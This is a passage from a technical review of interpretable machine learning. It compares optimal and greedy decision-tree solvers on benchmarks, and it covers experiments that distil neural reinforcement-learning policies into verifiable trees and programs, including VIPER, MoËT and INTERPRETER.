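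A continuous feature can have as many thresholds as there are examples, but the method skips most of them. Moving a threshold past ten examples switches only those ten to the other side of the split, so it can change the lowest achievable number of errors by at most ten. If a threshold leads to 130 errors and the best tree so far makes 100, no threshold within 30 examples of it can do better. This reasoning holds when the subtrees are optimal. With CART subtrees, the method may skip a good threshold, so it guarantees an optimal tree only at depth 2.

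Zou and colleagues tested trees of depth 2 to 8 on 59 datasets with between 47 and 60,807,600 samples. Eight had more than 10,000 samples. For the three largest, they used a lighter version that samples the data and stops early. Test accuracy on these eight datasets, in percent, was as follows.

| Dataset | Samples | CART, depth 4 | Moving-horizon, depth 4 | CART, depth 8 | Moving-horizon, depth 8 |
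|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avila | 10,430 | 56.58 | 60.75 | 74.87 | 91.53 |
| Eeg | 14,980 | 69.30 | 72.84 | 76.30 | 82.51 |
| Htru | 17,898 | 97.83 | 97.81 | 97.75 | 97.42 |
| Shuttle | 43,500 | 99.80 | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Skin | 245,057 | 97.37 | 98.72 | 99.49 | 99.91 |
| SUSY | 5,000,000 | 76.61 | 77.86 | 78.34 | 78.89 |
| HIGGS | 11,000,000 | 65.55 | 66.85 | 69.40 | 70.05 |
| WESAD | 60,807,600 | 57.46 | 61.33 | 80.26 | 85.38 |

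At depth 8, the average gain over CART is 3.66 percentage points, but the median is 0.6, and nearly all of the average gain comes from the Avila, Eeg and WESAD datasets. A depth-8 tree can have 256 leaves, which is a lot to read. At depth 4, where a tree has at most 16 leaves, the average gain is about 2 points.

The extra accuracy can take much more computing time. On SUSY at depth 8, CART took 76 seconds, while the moving-horizon method took more than 22 hours to gain half a percentage point. On Avila, the moving-horizon method took 14 seconds and gained almost 17 points. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with CART, then trying the light version, and running the full search only if the light version brings a meaningful improvement.

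On the 51 smaller datasets, the deepest trees overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training examples. At depth 8, the moving-horizon trees were more accurate than CART on the training data (98.55% against 96.70%) but less accurate on the test data (84.10% against 85.20%). When separate validation data were used to choose a penalty for tree size, on 25 datasets, the moving-horizon trees had higher average test accuracy than CART at every depth from 2 to 5, by roughly 1 point.

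Comparison with exact solvers was possible only for shallow trees. Quant-BnB finished 42 of the 51 small datasets at depth 3 within four hours, and none at depth 4. On those 42, the moving-horizon trees were 0.58 percentage points less accurate than the optimal trees on training data and 0.26 points less accurate on test data. On the eight larger datasets, with a 24-hour limit, Quant-BnB failed at both depths tested, while DL8.5 finished several at depth 4 and none at depth 8. It is therefore unknown how far the depth-8 trees in the table are from optimal.

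In an experiment on Avila, most of the improvement from re-optimising a depth-8 tree came from its first five levels, which gives some independent support for the idea behind SPLIT.

### Solvers that shrink the data

Another way to make exact search practical is to reduce the solver's search space. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) built two such methods on top of STreeD and tested them on five datasets with 10,459 to 786,363 examples and 230 to 758 yes/no features.

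Weighted STreeD merges duplicate examples. If a tree may use only 20 yes/no features, many loan applicants look identical, so the solver can replace 500 identical records with one record of weight 500. This doesn't change the best tree for those features. In 150 paired runs, merging made the solver 8.2 times faster on average and up to 121 times faster. It saved no time in a third of the runs, all at depth 2 or 3, where merging the records takes about as much time as it saves.

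Adaptive STreeD also chooses the features. It starts with the 20 that a random forest (a large collection of trees) ranks highest, finds the best tree for them, keeps the features that tree uses, and swaps the rest for new candidates. Each round can be exact for its 20 features, but the method may never try the combination of features that the best overall tree uses.

| Depth | Adaptive STreeD, median seconds | Full STreeD, median seconds |
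|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 98 |
| 4 | 18 | 607 (at the time limit) |
| 5 | 42 | no tree returned |
| 6 | 95 | no tree returned |
| 7 | 224 | no tree returned |

Where both methods returned trees, Tu and Fan found an average difference of less than 0.1 percentage points in training and test accuracy. DL8.5 returned trees at depths 5 to 7, but it hit the ten-minute limit in all 75 runs without proving any tree optimal. The full solver struggled at depth 4 on real data with hundreds of features, which is consistent with the limits van der Linden and colleagues measured on synthetic data.

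Hu, Chen and Allen (2026), in *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, start from a complete tree and repeatedly search for a subtree that would improve it. The procedure can stop at any time with a usable tree, and it needs to store only the subproblems of the subtree it is replacing. On some of 27 benchmark datasets, it proved optimality faster than general-purpose integer-programming solvers that started from the same CART tree. However, the proof applies only to trees that use a reduced list of thresholds, and Hu and colleagues show that this reduction can exclude the best tree overall.

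### What optimal trees gain over greedy ones

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how the experiments were set up. Researchers who proposed exact solvers usually gave CART the same depth limit as the optimal tree, and the optimal tree predicted better. Others let CART grow freely, and CART often predicted better. In one comparison, the greedy trees could reach depth 30, while GOSDT had such a high leaf penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

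Their own experiment covered 109 real two-class datasets and tuned both methods by cross-validation, which tests trees on training data held out from building them. With equal depth limits, the optimal trees had higher test accuracy than CART's by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART without a depth limit did marginally better than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times larger. Exact search therefore mainly gives a smaller tree for the same accuracy. The accuracy gap also varies widely between datasets, and Babbar and colleagues cite gaps of up to 10 points on some.

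More training data did not close the gap between greedy CART trees and optimal trees in experiments by van der Linden and colleagues. On synthetic data generated by trees of depth 3 with eight leaves, both methods reached 100% accuracy with more than 1,000 examples, but CART needed 11 leaves to do so. When CART was limited to the true depth of 3, its accuracy levelled off at 98%, however many examples it received. Beyond a certain point, more data only make CART choose the same locally best split more consistently. Similarly, with 10,000 training examples from a real dataset about electricity, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100.

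Another long-standing worry is that an exhaustive search will overfit, because it is better at finding patterns that exist only by chance. Without tuning, the optimal trees did overfit small samples, and were less accurate than CART trees of the same depth. Tuning the size of the tree removed the problem. Five ways of tuning, including limits on depth, limits on the number of tests and a penalty per leaf, led to about the same accuracy. The tuned optimal trees also stayed more accurate than CART when the data from the synthetic trees included wrong labels or noisy features.

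Exact solvers can also minimise errors directly. A greedy algorithm cannot simply do the same, because a useful first split may not remove any errors. If 400 of 1,000 loan applicants defaulted, a test might split them into two groups of 500 with 240 and 160 defaulters. Predicting repayment in both groups still makes 400 errors, although the second group is now much purer than the first. CART therefore chooses splits using a measure of purity instead of accuracy. An exact solver evaluates the finished tree, so it doesn't need this substitute. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees did significantly better on test data when the solver minimised errors directly.

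These results come from data that suit exact solvers. To keep running times manageable, the benchmark included only datasets with at most 50 features, no more than eight of them numeric, and at most 100,000 examples. On synthetic data with a slanted boundary and little noise, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees, although it needed far more leaves. A better search over small axis-aligned trees cannot solve this staircase problem.

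### The cost of yes/no features

Most of the fast solvers accept only yes/no features. A continuous feature such as income has to become a series of questions ("above 20,000?", "above 30,000?"), and a feature with 1,000 distinct values could produce 999 of them. Keeping them all makes the search very slow. Dropping some may remove the best threshold, though the resulting tree is just as easy to read.

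The loss can be as large as the benefit of optimal search. Zou and colleagues report average training accuracy for the 42 small datasets on which Quant-BnB finished:

| Method | Features | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | continuous | 84.10% | 87.99% |
| DL8.5 (optimal) | yes/no | 83.93% | 88.08% |
| Quant-BnB (optimal) | continuous | 84.70% | 89.44% |

On training data, the optimal trees built on yes/no features were no better than greedy trees built on the original data. Converting the features to yes/no form lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at depth 2 and 1.4 points at depth 3, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from exact search. On test data the loss was smaller, at 0.6 and 0.9 points, and DL8.5's optimal trees stayed slightly ahead of CART's greedy trees.

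A better choice of thresholds avoids most of this loss. Babbar and colleagues use threshold guessing, which trains an ensemble of one-test trees, collects the ensemble's thresholds, and discards those that make no difference to its performance. In an experiment with 2,000 examples from each of four datasets, keeping every threshold produced 3,000 to 5,000 features, and guessing left 40 to 60. SPLIT reached almost the same training objective with the smaller set and ran orders of magnitude faster. The experiment used a fairly high leaf penalty of 0.01, which favours small trees that need few thresholds.

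Tu and Fan varied the number of intervals per continuous feature in Weighted STreeD, at depths 2 to 4.

| Maximum intervals | Yes/no features, mean | Median seconds | Test accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1.5 | 78.77% |
| 20 | 202 | 7.3 | 79.28% |
| 100 | 512 | 119.7 | 79.26% |

Increasing the number of intervals from 5 to 20 added half a percentage point, but a further increase to 100 added nothing on average and took 16 times as long. These averages come from a single training/test split of each dataset, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean nothing.

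### Many good models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-developed GOSDT and SPLIT, has argued for years that people often use complex models where a simple one would do. She reasons that a dataset is finite and usually noisy, so many different models fit it almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read, so it makes sense to look for that model before settling for an unreadable one. Her argument is about what is likely on typical data, and parity shows that it cannot hold for every function and every type of readable model.

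Researchers call the collection of near-equally good models the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For trees, Babbar and colleagues define it as every tree whose cost is within a margin ε of the lowest cost:

```
cost(T) ≤ lowest cost + ε
```

Listing the whole set takes far longer than finding one optimal tree. For the bicycle data, an exact method took 14,330 seconds to compute the sets for ten resampled versions of the dataset. RESPLIT, which applies SPLIT's shortcut to the same problem, took 194 seconds and led to nearly identical conclusions about which features matter. With a margin of 0.01, RESPLIT found 27 trees for COMPAS, all in the true set. For Spambase, a junk email dataset, it found 1,422 trees, of which 850 were in the true set. A specialist could therefore reject a tree that relies on an implausible or unfair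 feature and choose another with almost no loss of accuracy.

This confirms the first part of Rudin's argument for small trees but leaves the second part open, because the margin is relative to the best small tree. Even if a neural network were 10 points more accurate than any small tree, hundreds of trees could still fall within the margin. Testing the second part requires comparing small trees with the most accurate model of any kind, and these benchmarks mostly compare trees with other trees. Comparing shallow trees with deep ones is a partial substitute because it shows whether a larger model would help.

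Making trees deeper usually doesn't help much on records about people and their finances. Tu and Fan's five datasets cover credit, reoffending, hospital patients with diabetes, and card transactions. Average training accuracy rose only from 80.1% at depth 4 to 81.0% at depth 7, and test accuracy peaked at depth 3, 4 or 5 on every dataset. Van der Linden and colleagues found a similar pattern across 109 datasets, where trees without a depth limit had only a marginal advantage over optimal trees of depth 5.

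On other datasets, however, accuracy rises sharply with depth. On Avila, a dataset of handwriting measurements from a medieval Bible, the accuracy of moving-horizon trees rose from 60.75% at depth 4 to 91.53% at depth 8, and Zou and colleagues reached 98.68% at depth 10. On WESAD, a dataset of wearable-sensor readings, accuracy rose from 61.33% to 85.38% between depths 4 and 8. Better search at depth 4 brought only small gains, which suggests that no small tree of this kind comes close to the accuracy of the deeper ones.

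Noise probably explains much of the difference. Whether someone reoffends depends on many things that no dataset records, so every model makes many errors, and the extra detail in a large tree often fits noise. The Avila labels can be predicted almost perfectly from the measurements, and each extra level of the tree captures more of a real pattern. Avila also has 12 classes, so a depth-4 tree has barely more than one leaf per class. A small optimal tree is therefore a good first choice for noisy tables with a few meaningful columns, but a poor one for precise measurements that interact in complicated ways.

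All of these benchmarks use tables of prepared features. Even Spambase, a dataset of emails, consists of word frequencies and similar counts rather than the text itself.

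## Experiments that copy a neural policy into a tree

The solver benchmarks start from a fixed table of labelled examples. A control task has no such table, but the experimenter can build one by running a trained neural network, recording every state it reaches, and labelling each state with the network's action. CART or any other tree learner can then fit the table. This is the simplest form of policy distillation, and it often produces a poor controller because the tree's own actions determine which states it has to handle.

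### Why the teacher's own episodes are not enough

Suppose a student picks a different action from its teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. One mistake can take the student to a state that the teacher never reaches and the training data don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the expected number of mistakes in an episode of T steps can therefore be as high as T²ε, compared with about Tε if mistakes had no later effects. For an episode of 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 250 expected mistakes instead of about 0.5.

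The problem appeared in experiments with two video games. In a racing game, a simple linear controller learned from the screen image to copy how a person steered a kart around a floating track. Extra laps of training data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained hardly any examples of how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data.

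Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states that it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action that the teacher would take there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new student on everything, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the student that performs best in validation. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on request, which a neural network can do automatically but a human driver would find tedious.

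Ross and colleagues also proved that, for certain kinds of learner, the best student's total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states that the students themselves reach. Here u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the teacher can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when one wrong push makes the pole fall, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain copying.

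### How VIPER weights the states

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although some matter far more than others. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama built VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, by keeping DAgger's loop and giving each state s a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

Here V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller takes action a in that state and the teacher chooses every later action. The weight is therefore the largest loss in expected return that a single action in s can cause. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and CART fits a tree to it.

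Suppose one leaf of a cart-pole tree covers two states, and the size limit prevents another split. In state A the pole is almost upright, and in state B it leans far to the right.

| State | Copies in the data | Q(left) | Q(right) | Weight | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 480 | 479 | 1 | 2% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 460 | 440 | 98% |

The teacher pushes left in A and right in B. With equal weights, CART labels the leaf "left", which matches the teacher in 90 of the 100 examples. But each of the ten mistakes in B loses 440 points of return, or 4,400 in total. With VIPER's weights, CART labels the leaf "right", which differs from the teacher in 90 examples but loses only 90 points in total. If the size limit allowed one more split, the weights would also make CART much more likely to separate A from B than to separate two states where either action would do.

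Agreement with the teacher can therefore be a misleading measure of a copy's quality. Bastani and colleagues built a task in which one policy matches the teacher in all but one state and earns nothing, while another disagrees with it in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum return.

The weights have two weaknesses. First, with three or more actions, a state gets a high weight if its worst action is disastrous, even if the only mistake the tree would make there is to choose a harmless second-best action. Second, many teachers learn a policy without learning Q-values, so VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. This measures how confident the teacher is, and a teacher can be confident about an action that makes little difference.

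In the original experiment on the Atari game Pong, the weights made trees much smaller. A game of Pong has 21 rounds, each worth +1 or −1. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return:

| Return | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A later experiment did not reproduce this advantage. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of equal size played Pong about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest several possible reasons. Their teacher had no Q-values of its own, so they took the weights from its action probabilities. They also used a richer kind of test in their trees and limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The benefit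 of the weights therefore seems to depend on good Q-values, how the experimenter limits the tree, or both.

The evidence for training on the student's own states is more dramatic. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran VIPER on Pong using only states from the teacher's games. The trees agreed with the teacher about as often as trees from the better methods did, but their average return was −7.6, compared with a perfect 21.0.

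The same experiment shows another way to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, also uses only the teacher's games, but it penalizes the tree according to how much harm its chosen action is estimated to do, rather than how much the worst available action would do. Dpic performed about as well as full VIPER, and its trees visited states much more like those the teacher visited. That would make them better explanations of the teacher, though the result comes from only three runs on one game. All of these trees had a size limit of 80, so perfect play required far fewer than the 769 nodes in the original experiment.

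### Tree sizes and machine checking

The original VIPER experiments covered four tasks, including cart-pole and half-cheetah. The version of cart-pole they used ended after 200 steps. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward by running.

| Task | Tree size, nodes | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
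| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The teacher for Atari Pong took the screen image as input, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues also tried fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy without a trained teacher. It reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

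The main aim was verification, meaning proof by computer that a policy has some desired property. One such property is robustness, which is how far the input numbers can move from a given state before the policy changes its action. In a tree, the computer can measure the distance to every leaf with a different action and take the smallest. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node DAgger tree.

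For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same seven numbers and checked it with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Checking four of the five states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth check was still unfinished after an hour. The distances for the network were also less precise, accurate only to within 0.1.

Toy Pong allowed a stronger proof because its rules of motion are known exactly. In this version, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses when the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. They wrote the tree and the game's rules as linear inequalities and had a solver search for any starting state that would lead to a loss.

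The 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that it can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball. By examining this case, the researchers found a region of the state space where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved that the controller never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

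The original network did not lose from that starting state, so copying had probably introduced the fault. A perfect average return is therefore weak evidence that a copy is safe. The tree's advantage was that a solver could find the fault and a person could then correct it, whereas the researchers had no way to tell whether the network had other faults.

The cart-pole proofs were narrower. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a simplified model of its motion. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore copied a controller from classical control theory instead, using a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. A solver proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree was stable near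 the balance point, again under an approximate model of the motion.

All of these checks remain practical even for trees far too large to read. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can trace any of its decisions through at most 16 comparisons, but would struggle to keep the whole tree in mind. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 tests, which would fill nearly 100 pages at 50 tests per page. In Lipton's terms, the larger trees are simulatable one decision at a time but not as whole models.

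Recent work on verification also relies on trees that are too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the networks that control teams of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time with 50 input features that the researchers designed for them, but only 78.2% of the time with the drones' raw observations.

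Software then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and calculated how likely various events were. The tree policies met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Their calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In simulations of the original networks, the probabilities were within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated for the trees. These results are not a strict guarantee, because the calculation relies on sampled data about how neighbouring drones behave.

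Farooq and Iqbal call their trees interpretable and point to the most frequently tested features, such as the distance to the nearest target, as an audit trail. But the trees for a team of five drones contain at least 9,000 tests in total, and a reader cannot predict what any drone will do from knowing which features are tested most often.

### Harder robots and pruned trees

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic distilled ten publicly available neural policies into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for six of them. The swimmer and Walker2d are simulated robots like the half-cheetah. In Lunar Lander, the controller fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently.

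| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks but earned only 56% of the teacher's return on the half-cheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves caused these losses. The tree's performance on Walker2d also varied widely between episodes.

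The percentage of its teacher's return that a tree keeps can be misleading, because it depends heavily on how good the teacher is. The original VIPER tree for the half-cheetah kept 96% of its teacher's return, but that teacher scored only 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree kept 56% but scored about 1,000 points more than the VIPER tree, with roughly a fifth as many leaves. The two experiments may have used different versions of the task, though.

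Results for Lunar Lander vary in the same way. When *DiPRL* (2026), a paper on learning programs as policies, reran VIPER, the tree scored 164 and its teacher 283. In *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019), the best VIPER tree scored about 215 and its teacher 191. The tree's share of the teacher's return ranges from 58% to 156% across the three experiments, mostly because the teachers were so different. The tree failed more clearly in the *DiPRL* rerun on DoorKey, a small grid world, where it scored 0.55 and its teacher 0.97.

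Ringer and Tokic then made their trees smaller. Their best pruning method counts how often the policy passes through each node, tries removing a batch of the least-visited ones, and runs the pruned tree to measure its return. If the return has fallen too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes whose removal lowers the return too much. This check matters because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. Each new tree only has to do nearly as well as the previous one, so small losses can add up until the return reaches a preset minimum.

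For Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the selected steps that they report include the following:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 769 | 230.6 ± 110.2 | 87.6% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
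| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

As the tree shrinks, the return drops to about half of the teacher's at 116 leaves and then recovers to 78% at 32 leaves. It may recover because pruning eventually removes branches that were harmful in the larger trees. Ringer and Tokic saw temporary improvements on other tasks too, and suggest that the original trees had overfitted.

Chance may also explain some of the rises and falls in return. Removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the average return by 38 points, but the returns of individual episodes vary by far more. If each average covers 100 episodes, the standard error of this difference is about 18 points, so the drop is probably real. With 20 episodes, the standard error would be about 41 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

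Picking the best tree from many noisy measurements also tends to favour trees that scored well by chance. A fair estimate of the 32-leaf tree's performance requires testing it on new episodes after selection, as Vasic and colleagues did with their best policies.

Even so, a tree with 32 leaves has only 31 tests and fits on one page. If the result holds up, a tree that small keeps more than three-quarters of the teacher's average return on this task. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people could follow the tree, and they note that a larger tree with clearly meaningful features might be easier to understand than a smaller one.

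### Mixtures of trees

Trees grow large partly because axis-aligned splits can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Vasic and colleagues showed this with a square grid where the best policy goes left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 nodes on a 10 × 10 grid.

The MoËT method combines several trees with a gate. The gate calculates one weighted sum of the state variables for each tree, and in the simplest version the tree with the highest sum chooses the action. Because the boundary between the states handled by two trees can be slanted, MoËT solved every grid with a single linear test and two leaves.

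On cart-pole, MoËT's best policy also consisted of two single-leaf trees, which makes it equivalent to a one-line formula. With x and v for the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω for the pole's angle and angular velocity, it is

```
push right if 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1, otherwise push left
```

The MoËT policy agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time, while VIPER's best tree, which had depth 6, agreed 97% of the time. Both scored the maximum return. On Lunar Lander, MoËT's best return was over 260, compared with about 215 for VIPER. VIPER's performance stopped improving at a depth of about 20, so deeper trees would probably not have matched MoËT.

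The gate makes the policy harder to read. With eight trees and the eight state variables of Lunar Lander, a reader has to do 64 multiplications to find out which tree applies before starting on its first test. Automated verification also takes longer with more trees. For cart-pole, it took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

Vasic and colleagues say that a person can easily simulate a small mixture, with trees of depth 10 or less and few features. This is plausible for following a single decision, but not for reading the whole model at that depth. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) decided against using MoËT because they found its advantage over VIPER too small to justify a more complicated policy.

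### Trees for several agents

Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to teams of agents and limited every tree to depth 6, or at most 64 leaves. Their simpler method, IVIPER, trains one tree at a time while neural networks control all the other agents. This works when only one agent needs a readable policy. But if every agent later switches to a tree, each tree's teammates will behave differently from the networks it trained with.

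MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each training example. It discards examples where too few of the trees would choose the right action, since one agent's correct action is often useless if its teammates choose wrongly. It also changes VIPER's weights to account for the different actions the other agents might take.

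In one of the three test tasks, two defenders must cover two targets so that an opponent cannot tell which is the real one. With trees of depth 4, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes against a range of opponents, and MAVIPER's succeeded in 77%. MAVIPER's defenders divided the targets between them. The first defender's tree mostly tested its position relative to the second target, and the second defender's tree mostly tested its position relative to the first. With IVIPER, both trees focused on the real target.

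When a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 replaced one agent's neural network, the team kept at least 75% of its original performance in all three tasks. The tasks were small simulations with 25-step episodes and at most four agents, so they are limited evidence about larger teams.

Coordination also makes the trees harder to interpret. Each one is small enough to read, but a reader can see why the first defender ignores the first target only by looking at the second defender's tree. To predict what a team will do, the reader has to work through every agent's tree at every step, using that agent's observations.

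### Richer tests and edits by hand

INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, keeps a single tree but adds tests on the difference between two features, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's height. It limits the number of leaves and then rewrites the tree as a short Python program.

With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their neural teachers on six of eight Atari games. In a separate comparison on the Atari games, no tree without the difference tests came close to its teacher, even with many nodes. The programs did not have to interpret the screen, because other software had extracted lists of objects and their coordinates from the games' memory.

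INTERPRETER also matched its teachers on the half-cheetah and the swimmer, but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. The half-cheetah result is hard to reconcile with Ringer and Tokic's. They based their distillation on Kohler and colleagues' method and used teachers from the same public collection, but recovered only 56% of the teacher's return with 1,024 leaves. The difference tests may partly explain the gap, but neither experiment isolates their effect on this task.

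The number of possible tests grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The game Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs, which was more than the tree learner could hold in memory. Kohler and colleagues solved this by removing features that never change, which left 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

They argue that differences are easy to understand because they usually represent a distance. This is true of the paddle and the ball, but not of some tests in their published programs. One in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Another program, which decides how much fertiliser to give a maize crop, subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. A reader can calculate these differences but will have trouble saying what they mean.

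The programs were readable enough for Kohler and colleagues to correct by hand. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the score rewards killing enemies, so both the neural network and the program neglected the divers. The researchers added one condition at the top of the 32-node program to send the submarine up. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

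Their Pong program had a less obvious flaw. One of its six conditions tested the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, so the mistake did no harm until the researchers changed the game to make the opponent stand still after returning the ball. The program then performed worse. Changing that condition to test the ball's position prevented the drop, without any retraining.

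This kind of correction depends on the program being short. A person can notice one suspicious variable among six conditions, but would be much less likely to find it among the 384 tests of the original VIPER tree for Pong. The short program also plays worse, scoring 15.5 out of 21.

In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program as more interpretable and easier to adjust than three other kinds of policy. They gave only their opinions and did not have to predict any of the program's actions.

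## Experiments that search directly for a readable policy

Unlike distillation, a direct search does not need a trained network to start from. The simplest methods search a set of readable policies, such as all formulas up to a certain length, by making discrete changes such as swapping one variable for another or adding a test to a tree. There is no gradient to show which discrete change would help, so the search usually has to score each candidate by running it in the task.

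Scoring a policy accurately takes many episodes when returns vary between them. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 100 and that two policies differ by 10 points on average. Each policy then needs about 800 episodes before the difference is twice its standard error. At that precision, a search through a million candidates would take 800 million episodes. A search of that size therefore has to use rougher scores or run most of its episodes on the candidates that look promising.

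### Trying every short formula

Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues (2012), in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, considered every formula with up to five or six symbols. Each formula scores the available actions, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. One task has a position y, a velocity v and an action a that is either −1 or 1. The best formula was (−y − v) × a, so the policy chooses −1 when y + v is positive and 1 when it is negative.

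The formulas could use eleven operators, five constants and the task's own variables, about 20 symbols in all for a small task. There are at most 20⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁷ strings of six symbols and about 4 × 10¹⁵ strings of 12. Most strings are not valid formulas, but the number of valid ones grows almost as fast. With three variables, there are 106,856 formulas of up to five symbols and 1,533,456 of up to six, a 14-fold increase. At that rate, there would be about 10¹³ formulas of up to 12 symbols. Running each for one episode, at a thousand episodes per second, would take more than 300 years.

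Many formulas give the same policy. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which action scores highest. Maes and colleagues compared the formulas' choices on 100 sample states and kept only the shortest formula from each group that made the same choices. For the task of driving a car up a hill, this reduced the 1,533,456 formulas to 10,626.

They then treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each formula is a machine, and each play is one episode. After running every formula once, the search repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

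```
average return so far + 2 / (number of episodes so far)
```

The second term favours formulas that have been tried in few episodes. The total budget was one million episodes for formulas of up to five symbols and ten million for those of up to six.

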